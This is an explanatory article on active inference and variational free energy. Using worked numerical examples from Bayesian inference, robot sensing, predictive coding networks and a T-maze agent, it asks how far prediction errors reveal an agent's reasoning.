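# Active inference in AI agents and what prediction errors reveal about their reasoning

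## What active inference is and how free energy works

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. It comes from neuroscience, mainly the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and engineers have since used it to design robots and software agents. According to the theory, an agent has a probability model of its surroundings, and its perception, learning and action all lower one quantity, variational free energy. Free energy roughly measures how poorly the agent's model and current beliefs explain its sensory input.

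An active inference agent produces prediction errors as it runs, which are the differences between the values its model predicted and the values it observed or inferred. Whether these errors reveal the agent's reasoning depends on what free energy is and where the agent's computation uses it. Explaining this requires some elementary probability.

### Hidden states and surprisal

An agent can't directly observe most of what matters to it. A doctor must infer a disease from a test result, and a robot must infer a cup's position from pixels. The disease and the cup's position are hidden states, written s, while the test result and the pixels are observations, written o. A generative model is the agent's probability model of how hidden states produce observations. It multiplies the prior p(s), the probability of each hidden state before the observation arrives, by the likelihood p(o|s), the probability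 of each observation given a hidden state. The product is the joint probability p(o,s).

Perception runs this model backwards, from the observation to its probable cause. Bayes' rule gives the answer, the posterior:

p(s|o) = p(o,s) / p(o)

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One person in a hundred has a disease. The test detects 95 percent of the people who have it and wrongly flags 15 percent of those who don't. The probability of being ill and testing positive is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, and the probability of being healthy and testing positive is 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.1485. The total probability of a positive result is therefore 0.158, so a patient who tests positive has a probability of 0.0095/0.158, or about 6 percent, of being ill.

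The total, p(o), is the model evidence for that observation, and the surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of p(o). Here the surprisal is 1.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An event that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and a one-in-a-thousand event has a surprisal of 6.9. Surprisal is a relation between an observation and a model, not an emotion. The same positive result would have a surprisal of 0.60 if the model had put the disease's prevalence at one half.

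Calculating p(o) by hand is easy with two hidden states, but the number of terms in the sum multiplies with each additional unknown. A small model with 80 unknowns, each with ten possible values, needs 10^80 terms, which de Vries notes is about the number of electrons in the universe. The exact posterior also requires p(o). In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) treat this as the central difficulty for any real agent, which should avoid surprising observations but cannot calculate how surprising they are.

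### Free energy and its two rearrangements

The way round, which active inference borrows from machine learning, is to guess and improve. The agent holds an approximate belief q(s), some distribution over hidden states that it can represent, and adjusts it towards the posterior. This calls for a measure of how far apart two distributions lie, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

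KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) )

where the sum runs over all hidden states. The divergence is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. (It is not quite a distance, since swapping q and p generally changes the result.) But the agent cannot compute the divergence from the posterior, because the posterior is the very thing it lacks. What it can compute, for any state it cares to consider, is the joint probability p(o,s), by multiplying prior and likelihood. Variational free energy uses that instead:

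F = E_q[ ln q(s) − ln p(o,s) ]

E_q means the average over hidden states, weighted by the belief q. Two substitutions bring out what F measures. Replace p(o,s) by p(s|o) p(o), and the term ln p(o), which does not depend on s, comes out of the average:

F = KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s|o) ] − ln p(o)

Free energy, F, is the divergence of the belief from the true posterior plus the surprisal of the observation. A divergence is never negative, so F cannot fall below the surprisal, and it equals the surprisal exactly when the belief is the posterior. Changing the belief does not change the surprisal of an observation already made, so any change of belief that lowers F must bring the belief closer to the posterior. An agent can therefore approximate the posterior by minimising F, which it can compute, instead of carrying out the intractable sum.

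Replace p(o,s) by p(o|s) p(s) instead, and the same quantity becomes

F = KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s) ] − E_q[ ln p(o|s) ]

The left-hand term is complexity, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The right-hand term, leaving out its minus sign, is accuracy, which is the log probability of the agent's observation given each possible state, averaged over the belief. A belief with low free energy explains the observation well without moving further from the prior than the observation warrants.

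De Vries's test illustrates the trade-off. The table gives the free energy, in nats, of four possible beliefs after a positive result. The surprisal is 1.845 in every row, and rounding changes the last digit of some values.

| Belief that the patient is ill | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Divergence from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the prior) | 0 | −1.879 | 1.879 | 0.034 |
| 6% (the posterior) | 0.059 | −1.786 | 1.845 | 0 |
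| 50% | 1.614 | −0.974 | 2.589 | 0.744 |
| 95% | 4.177 | −0.144 | 4.320 | 2.475 |

The bottom row shows the belief of someone who mistakes the test's 95 percent detection rate for the chance of disease. That belief accounts for the positive result almost perfectly, but its complexity is more than four nats.

In practice an agent searches only among beliefs with a convenient form, such as bell curves or beliefs that treat the hidden states as independent of one another. If the true posterior is not among them, F stays above the surprisal however long the agent searches. De Vries treats the surprisal as a penalty for a model that represents the world poorly, and the excess as a penalty for imperfect inference with that model. A somewhat worse model can therefore have a lower F if inference with it is accurate and takes little computation. When the model's noise follows bell curves, a large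 part of F consists of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision (inverse variance), which is why researchers often switch between the terms "free energy" and "prediction error".

Variational free energy depends on observations and probabilities and is not a physical energy measured in joules. Gottwald and Braun (2020) recount in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* that free energy in thermodynamics is the part of a system's energy that can do work, its total energy minus temperature times entropy. Variational free energy can similarly be written as an average "energy", −ln p(o,s), minus the entropy of the belief, and the name comes from that resemblance. Friston and colleagues warned against mixing up the two in 2009, although Kenny (2026) complains in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that Friston's early writings often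 did so and confused many readers.

### From perception to action

Changing a belief can remove only the divergence from free energy. The surprisal depends on the observation, so the agent has to observe something else to lower it, which requires action. Perception adjusts the agent's predictions to fit its sensory signals, while Friston and colleagues describe action as changing the signals to fit the predictions.

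If an animal's model assigns high probability to blood sugar in the healthy range and its blood sugar drops, the animal can lower F by correctly inferring the drop. But F falls only as far as a change in belief can bring it, and the animal's readings remain improbable under the model until it eats. The model's probabilities describe what usually happens, but they also act as preferences, because an active inference agent assigns high probability in advance to the outcomes it seeks. So a "surprising" outcome in this literature is often an unwanted one.

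In an extreme example, Friston and colleagues simulated an agent whose model predicted that it would travel along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path from chaos theory that never repeats. In its actual environment, anything left alone drifted to a standstill. But the model allowed for random departures from the predicted motion with a standard deviation of only 0.00034, so standing still produced very large prediction errors, which the agent cancelled by moving along the predicted path. It stayed on the path even when outside forces pushed it. With action switched off, the same forces pushed it randomly around its resting point. A shrinking prediction error therefore doesn't by itself show whether an agent has revised its beliefs or changed its surroundings.

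Newcomers to the theory often ask why such an agent does not find a dark room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in the dark. Friston and colleagues reply that animals do this when they go to bed, but cannot stay there indefinitely because they eventually become thirsty and hungry, which are improbable states for a living animal. This reply depends on what the agent's model contains. An agent whose model gave high probability to darkness and put no weight on food would have no reason to leave.

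F can only be calculated from an observation the agent already has, so the agent needs another quantity, expected free energy (G), to choose between future actions. The agent uses G to score each policy, which is an action or sequence of actions it is considering. G is lower when the agent expects the policy to lead to preferred outcomes and provide information.

### Where the theory came from

The idea that perception is a kind of inference goes back to the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that a perceiver uses internal models to anticipate and match what the senses deliver. Helmholtz also introduced the concept of thermodynamic free energy that bears his name, but Gottwald and Braun point out that he never connected the two ideas. Machine learning researchers connected them in the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced the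 variational method of approximate inference, and Peter Dayan, Hinton and two colleagues built it into a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. One pathway in the network infers causes from inputs, another generates inputs from causes, and training lowers variational free energy.

The theory's other source was neuroscience. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of the visual cortex based on predictive coding, in which each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below, and only the error in that prediction travels upwards. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, presents Friston's account of perception as an extension of their model. Friston set out his account as a theory of the brain in a 2005 paper on cortical responses. By 2009 the theory also covered action, and over the following decade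 researchers extended it to algorithms for agents that plan and to a physics of any system that maintains itself.

### A principle about systems and a recipe for agents

Those two directions have separate names, though many authors use them interchangeably. The free energy principle is a claim about any system that persists. Its usual derivation, which de Vries summarises, assumes that the system and its environment change partly at random, that they settle into a stable distribution of states in the long run, and that a boundary of sensory and active states separates the inside of the system from the outside. Under these assumptions, the system's inner and active states tend to move towards more probable configurations, which have lower surprisal. This counts as inference only if the inner states are read as encoding a belief about the outside, and de Vries grants that the dynamics do not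 require that reading. The review *On Bayesian mechanics* likewise describes systems that "look as if" they estimate posteriors. Critics dispute how much such a description explains.

In the narrower sense, active inference is a method for building agents. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps: equipping an agent with a generative model, fitting the model to observations by minimising variational free energy, and selecting the actions with the lowest expected free energy. The resulting program stores its beliefs and model explicitly, as arrays of numbers that people can inspect.

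Active inference does not depend on the free energy principle. Kenny derives it without the principle, for agents whose world moves in discrete steps between hidden states. He treats future states and observations as additional unknowns alongside the present ones and minimises a single Kullback-Leibler divergence over all of them, without using expected free energy. A robot that navigates well by active inference is not evidence that cells or brains minimise free energy. Even if the principle were true of every persisting thing, it would not follow that active inference makes good robots. De Vries, who advocates the approach, describes the engineering case for it as largely unvalidated, with most of the advertised advantages shown only in small-scale experiments.

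### Preferences in place of rewards

The standard alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward for the states it reaches and learns to maximise the expected total. In 2009, Friston and colleagues set out to show that an agent can do without rewards. They used the mountain-car problem, a benchmark in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back away from its goal to gain speed. They specified only a distribution of desired states, and the agent's behaviour reproduced the policies that reinforcement learning finds. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) generalised this approach by replacing the value function with prior beliefs about the states an agent should occupy.

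*The Missing Reward* (Wen, 2025) presents a thought experiment in which a laboratory assistant is told to complete an enzyme assay efficiently. When the mixture turns acidic, an agent rewarded for speed might dump in concentrated base and splash corrosive liquid, so engineers would have to add a penalty for that and for every other hazard they could think of. Wen argues that an active inference agent would measure the acidity first and titrate carefully, because its model includes a preference against spills. But someone has to put that preference into the model, and an engineer who never thought of spills would leave them out of a list of preferences just as they would leave them out of a reward function.

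Da Costa and colleagues show that the logarithm of a preference can be treated as a reward, and a reward as the logarithm of a preference. If an agent's preferences assign probability 0.8 to reaching its charger and 0.2 to missing it, the reward for reaching it is in effect higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. They also prove that if the preferences put all their weight on the paths with the greatest reward, the standard form of active inference picks reward-maximising actions, though this is guaranteed only when it plans a single step ahead. A recursive version called sophisticated inference does so over any finite number of steps.

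Active inference still differs from reinforcement learning, but less than the slogans suggest. An active inference agent always has a model of its environment, whereas some reinforcement learning agents only store which actions led to reward in which situations. The active inference agent's objective also depends on both its beliefs and the states of the world, so gathering information is a goal in itself. As de Vries concedes, reinforcement learning can add this goal too, usually as a separate bonus. The explicit beliefs appeal to anyone who wants to inspect an agent's reasoning, because they specify what a prediction error is about.

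### Three questions for any signal

If an agent's free energy or prediction error rises just before it changes its conclusion, how much that reveals about its reasoning depends on three questions. The same questions apply whether the signal comes from a single sensor or from a language model reading its own text.

Gottwald and Braun distinguish models of what an agent actually does while reasoning from "as if" models, which an observer uses to describe its behaviour. Both kinds of model can apply to a single program. The updating routine that Kenny uses is certain to lower the divergence at every step, but it doesn't need to calculate the divergence. A programmer can add that calculation to help find bugs.

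Free energy alone can't distinguish poor inference about a common event from perfect inference about a rare one. In the table above, a belief of 50 percent after a positive test has a free energy of 2.589 nats. An agent that inferred perfectly would have the same free energy after any observation to which its model gave a probability of 7.5 percent. A faulty sensor or a wrong model can also produce this value.

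Even a perfect correlation between a signal and an agent's conclusions cannot show whether changing the signal would change the conclusions. Suppose a program applies Bayes' rule directly to the medical test while an observer logs the surprisal of each result. A positive result has a surprisal of 1.85 nats and leads to a 6 percent probability of disease; a negative one has a surprisal of 0.17 nats and leads to a probability of 0.06 percent. Over a thousand patients, the surprisal predicts every conclusion but causes none of them, because both follow from the test result. The observer could double every logged figure or delete the log without changing the program's answers. A second program searches for the belief with the lowest free energy, and its conclusions and surprisals match the first program's for every patient. But if the complexity term is removed from the quantity it minimises,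 its conclusion after a positive test changes from a 6 percent probability of disease to complete certainty that the patient is ill.

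## One estimate from a sensor and a prior

A reader can work out every quantity in the theory by hand for a robot with a single distance sensor. Before it takes a reading, the robot expects a wall about 10 centimetres away. Its prior is a bell curve with mean 10 and variance 4, which puts about two-thirds of the probability within 2 centimetres of the mean. The sensor then reads 16 centimetres, and its readings scatter around the true distance with variance 2.

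Precision is inverse variance, so the sensor has a precision of 1/2 and the prior a precision of 1/4. Because the sensor is twice as precise, the posterior mean is 14, two-thirds of the way from the prior mean of 10 to the sensor reading of 16. The precisions add up to 3/4, so the posterior variance is 4/3. When the prior and the sensor noise are both Gaussian, Bayes' rule requires only these calculations. An active inference agent reaches the same estimate by starting with a guess and adjusting it to lower its free energy.

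### Two errors that balance

Suppose the robot's belief is a bell curve with variance 4/3 and a mean, m, that the robot can move. The definition of free energy then reduces to

F = ½ [ (16 − m)² / 2 + (m − 10)² / 4 ] + 1.815

The bracket contains two squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision. The sensory error, 16 − m, is the difference between the reading and the value the belief predicts for it. The prior error, m − 10, is the distance between the inferred value and the expected one. The constant depends on the variances but not on m. The robot lowers F by gradient descent, which means moving m a little in whichever direction makes F fall:

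change in m = k × [ (16 − m) / 2 − (m − 10) / 4 ]

Here k is the step size. The sensory error pushes the estimate up and the prior error pushes it down, each in proportion to its precision. With k = 1 and a start at the prior mean, the robot takes these steps:

| Step | Estimate m | Sensory error | Weighted | Prior error | Weighted | F (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10.81 |
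| 1 | 13 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 5.19 |
| 2 | 13.75 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 3.75 | 0.94 | 4.84 |
| 3 | 13.94 | 2.06 | 1.03 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 4.82 |
| Settled | 14 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.81 |

The estimate stops moving at 14 because the weighted errors there are equal. The raw errors are still 2 and 4, and no estimate could bring both to zero. Prediction error can therefore remain even after inference has finished correctly. The belief is now the exact posterior, so its free energy of 4.81 nats equals the surprisal of the reading.

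This program must compute the two weighted errors because its update consists of them, but it never has to compute F. Changing the errors also changes the estimate, which settles at 14.8 if an engineer doubles the weighted sensory error at every step.

Another program could reach 14 in one line, by starting at the prior mean of 10 and adding two-thirds of the gap between it and the reading. The "prediction error" in that formula is the whole gap, 6. The program never calculates the differences between the final estimate and the reading (2) or the prior mean (4). So two engineers who log "the prediction error" of a robot that reads 16 and estimates 14 may record different numbers.

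Bogacz works through a nonlinear version, in which a simple animal infers the size of a food item from the light it reflects. Brightness grows with the square of size. The animal expects a size of 3, the observed brightness is 2, and both variances are 1. Gradient descent brings the estimate to about 1.6. The light is 0.46 dimmer than this estimate predicts, and the estimate is 1.43 below the expected size. These unequal errors balance, despite having equal precisions, because the sensory error is multiplied by the rate at which brightness changes with size, which is about 3 at this estimate.

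Bogacz also builds the calculation out of neuron-like nodes, with a separate node for each error. Each error node inhibits itself in proportion to the variance, so its activity settles at the error divided by the variance. But the nodes start at zero, and the network tends to oscillate before it converges. An error node would therefore show little activity early on, when the mismatch between estimate and input is largest.

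### What the settled values leave open

Three robots with the same sensor all read 16, but they started with different priors:

| Prior mean | Prior variance | Conclusion | Sensory error | Weighted sensory error | F (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 4.81 |
| 12 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 3.61 |
| 10.94 | 2 | 13.47 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 4.81 |

An observer who knows only the conclusion and the sensory error can't tell whether a robot loosely expected 10 or more firmly expected 12. The difference matters when the data change. If the sensor had read 6, the first robot would have concluded 7.3 and the second 9. Free energy distinguishes these two robots, but not the robot that expected 10 from the one that expected 10.94, even though those two reach different conclusions.

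A high free energy is as ambiguous here as in the medical test. Suppose a robot has the original prior and its belief has the right variance but is still centered on 10. Its free energy is 10.8 nats, the same as that of a robot that has finished its inference perfectly after a reading of 20.4. The separate errors distinguish the two robots better than the total does. The unfinished robot has a weighted error of 3 from the sensor and 0 from the prior, so its estimate is about to move. The finished robot's two errors balance at 1.73 each.

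The same difficulty affects an agent's whole model of its surroundings. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) defines when an agent's model and its environment count as equivalent, using a branch of mathematics that compares systems by their outputs. The two can produce the same observations over time, which keeps prediction error low, even if their internal structures differ. Persistently low error is evidence that a model predicts well, but it does not establish that the agent represents the actual causes of its observations.

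Free energy for a continuous quantity also depends on the units. The model gives a distance reading a probability density, here a probability per centimetre, so the density changes with the unit. The settled robot's free energy is 7.12 nats in millimetres, 0.21 in metres and negative in kilometres, though its reasoning is the same in each case. The difference in free energy between two beliefs about the same reading does not depend on the unit, so settling at 14 always lowers F by 6 nats. The weighted errors do change, falling from 1 to 0.1 when centimetres are converted to millimetres.

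Conventions also differ between authors. Bogacz defines F as the negative of free energy, so his animal maximises it, and his prediction errors are already divided by the variance. His animal also holds a single best guess with no spread around it. An alarm threshold set for one program's free energy is therefore meaningless for another's unless both use the same units and definitions.

### A wrong belief with little error

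So far the robots have had the right variances. In Bogacz's model, the animal learns them from its own errors. It raises its estimate of a variance when squared errors are larger than expected and lowers it when they are smaller. On average, the estimate stops changing when it equals the mean squared error. This takes many observations, and until then an agent with the wrong variances can reach a false conclusion even if its reasoning is sound.

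Suppose the wall is about 16 centimetres away, but the robot's prior has a variance of 0.1 instead of 4. The robot estimates 10.29 centimetres, almost ignoring a good sensor. A robot with the original prior reaches the same estimate if it wrongly assigns its sensor a variance of 80, because the estimate depends on the two precisions only through their ratio. The robot with the overconfident prior, however, is left with weighted errors of 2.86 and a free energy of 9.86 nats. The robot that assigns its sensor too much variance has weighted errors of 0.07 and a free energy of 3.35 nats, which is lower than the 4.81 nats of the robot that got the answer right.

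A prior that is too precise relative to the senses produces a false belief, whether the agent trusts the prior too much or the sensor too little. The weighted error is small only in the second case, because the agent discounts the evidence against the prior. An observer who watched for large errors would therefore notice an overconfident prior but miss a distrusted sensor.

In *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013) used this mechanism to simulate hallucinations in an agent that recognises birdsong. A slowly changing upper level of the agent's model predicts the pattern of the song, and a lower level predicts individual chirps. When they left out the last three chirps, the agent with normal precisions produced a burst of prediction error at the first missing chirp and, briefly, a faint illusory chirp at the right time but too low in pitch.

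When Adams and colleagues reduced the upper level's precision, the agent missed a chirp that was present, and its response to the omission shrank. Its predictions were so weak that nearly everything was mildly surprising. They then also cut the sensory precision about 55-fold, lowering its natural logarithm from 2 to −2. The agent now perceived a song that lost track of the real one and continued after the real one had stopped. Its prediction errors persisted but were smaller, because the agent multiplied each one by a much lower precision.

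The upper level's precision was still reduced when this happened, so the simulated hallucination required only that the agent trust the sensory signal even less than its prior, not that the prior be unusually confident. Adams and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in psychosis is too little precision in prior beliefs, and they treat the loss of sensory precision as a possible compensation for it. Trusting the senses too much can also give an agent false beliefs. In their example, a driver with an oversensitive temperature warning light takes the car to a garage. The mechanics find nothing wrong, but the light keeps flashing, and the driver, who still believes it, reasonably begins to suspect the garage.

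Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, simulated a later agent that can also act. It takes turns listening and speaking, and has to infer whether it is hearing a voice. Its expectations come partly from its policy, so when it believes it is in the listening part of a conversation, it expects someone to talk. A precision parameter sets how reliably a voice produces sound and its absence produces silence. When this precision was low, the agent could infer a voice during silence. Wishful thinking didn't cause this, because the agent didn't prefer voices to silence.

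Silence can fail to correct an agent's false belief that a voice is present if the agent distrusts its hearing. Suppose the agent gives a voice a probability of 0.9 before it listens. If it thinks its hearing is 90 percent reliable, silence lowers that probability to 0.5, with a surprisal of 1.71 nats. If it thinks its hearing is no better than a coin toss, silence leaves the probability at 0.9 and the surprisal is only 0.69 nats, so the agent is less surprised when it keeps the false belief.

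The low precision could have several causes. *Computational Mechanism for the Effect of Psychosis Community Treatment*, a review that describes the same agent, mentions outside noise, poor transmission within the brain and a lack of attention.

Experiments in people give the general idea some support. Benrimoh and colleagues cite work by Powers and colleagues, who used conditioning to make volunteers hear sounds that were absent. People who hear voices, including some without psychosis, were more susceptible, and prior beliefs had more weight in a Bayesian model of their responses. The simulation program uses precisions directly, but the researchers inferred the volunteers' precisions from behaviour, which leaves open whether the brain computes anything similar.

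### From one estimate to a network

Bogacz's model extends to the layered networks of predictive coding, where an estimate in a middle layer receives two errors. One measures how far the estimate is from the layer above's prediction, and the other measures how badly the estimate predicts the layer below. The estimate settles where the two errors balance, as the robot's did at 14. Input that the network cannot explain leaves large errors in the bottom layer, and in that sense the errors still measure surprise.

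That changes when engineers train such a network to give correct answers. Engineers usually train neural networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how much the final error would change if each connection weight changed slightly (the gradient). *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* explains that neuroscientists doubt the brain does this, because the update to a connection in one layer depends on activity in all the layers beyond it, while biological connections are thought to change mainly in response to nearby activity. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) showed that a predictive coding network can approximate the same updates using local information.

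For this purpose predictions run from the input towards the output. If the activity of layer k is h_k, and f_k is the prediction of it from the layer before, the network minimises

E = ½ Σ ‖ h_k − f_k(h_{k−1}) ‖²

This is the robot's sum of squared errors again, with every variance set to 1. When the network receives an image and no label, each layer can take the value predicted for it. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, describes how the error nodes then decay to zero. This happens with both a familiar photograph and random noise, so the errors left after the network has settled on an answer don't show whether the input was strange.

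During training, a label fixes the output, and this produces prediction errors. For example, suppose a network has an input of 1, one hidden unit and one output, connected by two weights of 0.5. Without a label, the hidden unit takes the value 0.5 and the output is 0.25. The trainer then fixes the output at the correct answer, 1. The input still predicts 0.5 for the hidden unit, but an output of 1 would require a hidden value of 2. The hidden unit settles at 0.8, leaving an error of 0.6 at the output and 0.3 at the hidden unit.

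The hidden error is the output error multiplied by the weight between them. Song and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, give the general equations. Once activity stops changing, they imply

ε_l = f′(x_l) ∘ (w_l)ᵀ ε_{l+1}

where ε_l is the error in layer l, x_l its activity, f′ the slope of the units' response, w_l the weights to the next layer, and ∘ multiplication unit by unit. Backpropagation passes its error signals back by the same rule, but leaves the activities at their original values. In the small network its signals are 0.75 at the output and 0.375 at the hidden unit. Both methods then change each weight in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. That gives 0.3 and 0.48 for the two weights under predictive coding, and 0.375 for each under backpropagation.

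The hidden error is best understood as that unit's share of the responsibility for a wrong output. With the same input, a label of 0.25 gives a hidden error of zero, and a label of −0.5 gives −0.3. If the second weight were zero, the hidden error would be zero for any output error, because the unit would have no effect on the output. Changing a hidden error during training changes the weights, which changes the network's later answers. After training, these errors vanish and play no part in the network's final answer.

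The difference from backpropagation may also be useful. Song and colleagues use the term "prospective configuration" for activity settling before the weights change. In the example, the hidden unit first moves to 0.8, which suits the correct answer better, and the weight change then makes that value easier to reach. Song and colleagues reported that this process performed better than backpropagation on some tasks in which the network learns from a continuing stream of data.

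### When the errors match backpropagation

The two methods give nearly the same errors if the trainer nudges the output slightly towards the label, instead of fixing it there, and divides the resulting errors by the strength of the nudge. With a strength of 0.01, the hidden error in the small network is 0.0037, or 0.370 after division, compared with 0.375 for backpropagation. The match becomes exact as the strength of the nudge approaches zero.

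In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used this approach to train the first predictive coding network on the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from the ten-layer network's five best guesses for 13.23 percent of test images, compared with 12.20 percent for the same network trained by backpropagation. Their best method compared a nudge towards the label with a nudge away from it, so the same image and label produced errors of opposite sign. The size of these errors depended on the nudge strength the researchers chose, although in a smaller network, varying it from 0.0002 to 0.1 made little difference to final accuracy. A raw error from such a network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the direction and strength of the nudge.

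Fixing the output at the label can also give nearly the same gradients as backpropagation if the network is much wider than it is deep. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proves this for linear networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs. Once such a network settles, its energy equals its ordinary squared-error loss divided by a number that depends on the weights. In the small network, this divisor is 1 plus the square of the second weight, or 1.25, which is why the first weight's update is 0.3 instead of 0.375. If the weights are scaled suitably, the divisor approaches 1 as width grows relative to depth, and the relative difference between the gradients shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width.

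Innocenti and colleagues also found close agreement in nonlinear networks, including small transformers (the type of network behind most language models), provided that activity seemed to have settled. Settling took up to 100,000 steps per weight update in their deepest models, and they trained each network for only 100 updates.

*Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (Seely and Gould, 2026) gives each layer an extra variable that accumulates the layer's prediction errors as the network settles. In linear networks, the accumulated values converge to the exact backpropagation signals, while the activities return to their values from before the label arrived. In the small network, the hidden unit would return to 0.5, with a prediction error of zero and an accumulated signal of 0.375. A researcher who measured only prediction error would therefore miss the unit's learning signal.

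Depth has been the main practical obstacle for predictive coding. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) describes training networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks by rescaling their weights and activity. Seely and Gould found that at that depth, ordinary predictive coding was still well short of backpropagation's accuracy when the layers were narrow, and its errors stayed concentrated near the output. The accumulated signals in their method spread almost evenly through the network, which matched backpropagation's accuracy.

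Part of the difficulty is how far information about the label has to travel. If each layer communicates only with its neighbours, the information needs at least 127 rounds of messages to reach the first layer of a 128-layer chain. Before then, an error of zero in the first layer may mean only that the information has not arrived. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, shortened the distance by folding the chain into a grid and adding links between neighbouring points. In a grid of 65,536 units, a signal from the output can reach every unit within 258 steps. The versions they trained had 256 units and reached 97.64 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.55 percent for a 128-layer network trained by backpropagation.

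They also measured how closely the learning signals after 32 rounds matched those the same network would produce once fully settled. A score of 1 means the signals point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Penalising leftover prediction error during training raised the match from 0.35 to 0.93, but accuracy after one pass through the data rose only from 92.67 to 92.75 percent. Over twenty passes with the penalty, the leftover errors shrank by about a third, yet the match fell from 0.93 to 0.88.

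## An agent in a maze that checks a cue before choosing

An active inference agent chooses between policies by scoring the observations it predicts under each one. This score is the expected free energy, G. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) treats G and variational free energy, F, as distinct quantities with different uses, despite their similar names.

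Researchers usually explain G with the T-maze, a task that Friston and colleagues used in 2015 to study information-seeking. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023) follows their layout closely. An agent has two moves to find a reward in either the left or the right arm. It doesn't know which arm holds the reward, but a cue at a separate location shows which one. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021), the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered, so it can't correct a wrong guess. An agent that values information visits the cue and then the arm it indicates, whereas a purely goal-directed agent goes straight to an arm.

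### Scoring each option

Suppose the left and right arms are equally likely to be the better one. The better arm gives a reward with probability 0.9, the other arm gives one with probability 0.1, and the cue always correctly identifies the better arm. The agent's log preferences are +2 for a reward, 0 for a neutral outcome such as reading the cue, and −2 for a loss, meaning choosing an arm and getting no reward.

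*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) gives a common form of G:

G(π) = − E[ ln p_C(o) ] − E[ KL[ q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π) ] ]

Here π is a policy and p_C(o) is the agent's preference for outcome o. Both averages run over the outcomes the agent predicts under π. The divergence measures how far an outcome moves the agent's belief about the hidden state, which can differ from how surprising the outcome is. The average divergence is the expected information gain.

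The cue always moves the agent from even odds to certainty about the reward's location, which removes ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of uncertainty. Entering an arm also removes some uncertainty, but less. If the agent enters the left arm and finds a reward, its probability that the reward belongs on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if it finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.1. Either way, 0.325 nats of uncertainty remain, so entering the arm has removed 0.368 nats.

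At this stage, every option has an expected preference value of zero, because the cue is neutral and the agent believes each arm is equally likely to give +2 or −2. G is therefore −0.693 for the cue and −0.368 for each arm.

It turns these scores into choice probabilities with the softmax rule:

P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′))

where the sum runs over all the policies available. The cue's share is 2/(2 + 1.445 + 1.445), or 0.41. If the agent visits the cue and it points left, the agent scores the options again.

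| Option | Expected log preference | Information gain | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cue: visit the cue | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0.41 |
| Before the cue: left arm | 0 | 0.368 | −0.368 | 0.30 |
| Before the cue: right arm | 0 | 0.368 | −0.368 | 0.30 |
| After "left": return to the cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| After "left": left arm | 1.6 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.80 |
| After "left": right arm | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.03 |

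The agent now knows where the reward is, so no option can tell it more. It favours the left arm because it will probably find the reward there. The options now differ only in the preference part of G, whereas before the cue they differed only in the information part.

The change can also happen gradually, over many trials. In a simulation in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), the reward was always in the left arm. Over 32 trials, the rat learned this and switched from seeking information to collecting the reward. In the maze above, if experience had raised the agent's probability for the left arm to 0.9 before its first move, the cue would provide only 0.325 nats of information. The agent would go straight left with probability 0.71 and visit the cue with probability 0.24.

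A separate setting controls how consistently the agent picks the best option. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) multiply G by an adjustable number before applying the softmax. If that number were 4 instead of 1, the agent would visit the cue first with probability 0.65. From the choices alone, an observer couldn't tell this agent from one that kept the number at 1 but had differences in G four times as large.

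### Risk and ambiguity

The information gain can be written another way. It equals the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state. For an arm, this is 0.693 − 0.325, which again gives 0.368. Substituting this into G gives

G(π) = KL[ q(o|π) ‖ p_C(o) ] + E[ H[ p(o|s) ] ]

The left-hand term is risk, the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. The right-hand term is ambiguity, the average entropy (H) of outcomes given the hidden state. Ambiguity is high where the agent would be unsure what it will observe even if it knew everything about the maze.

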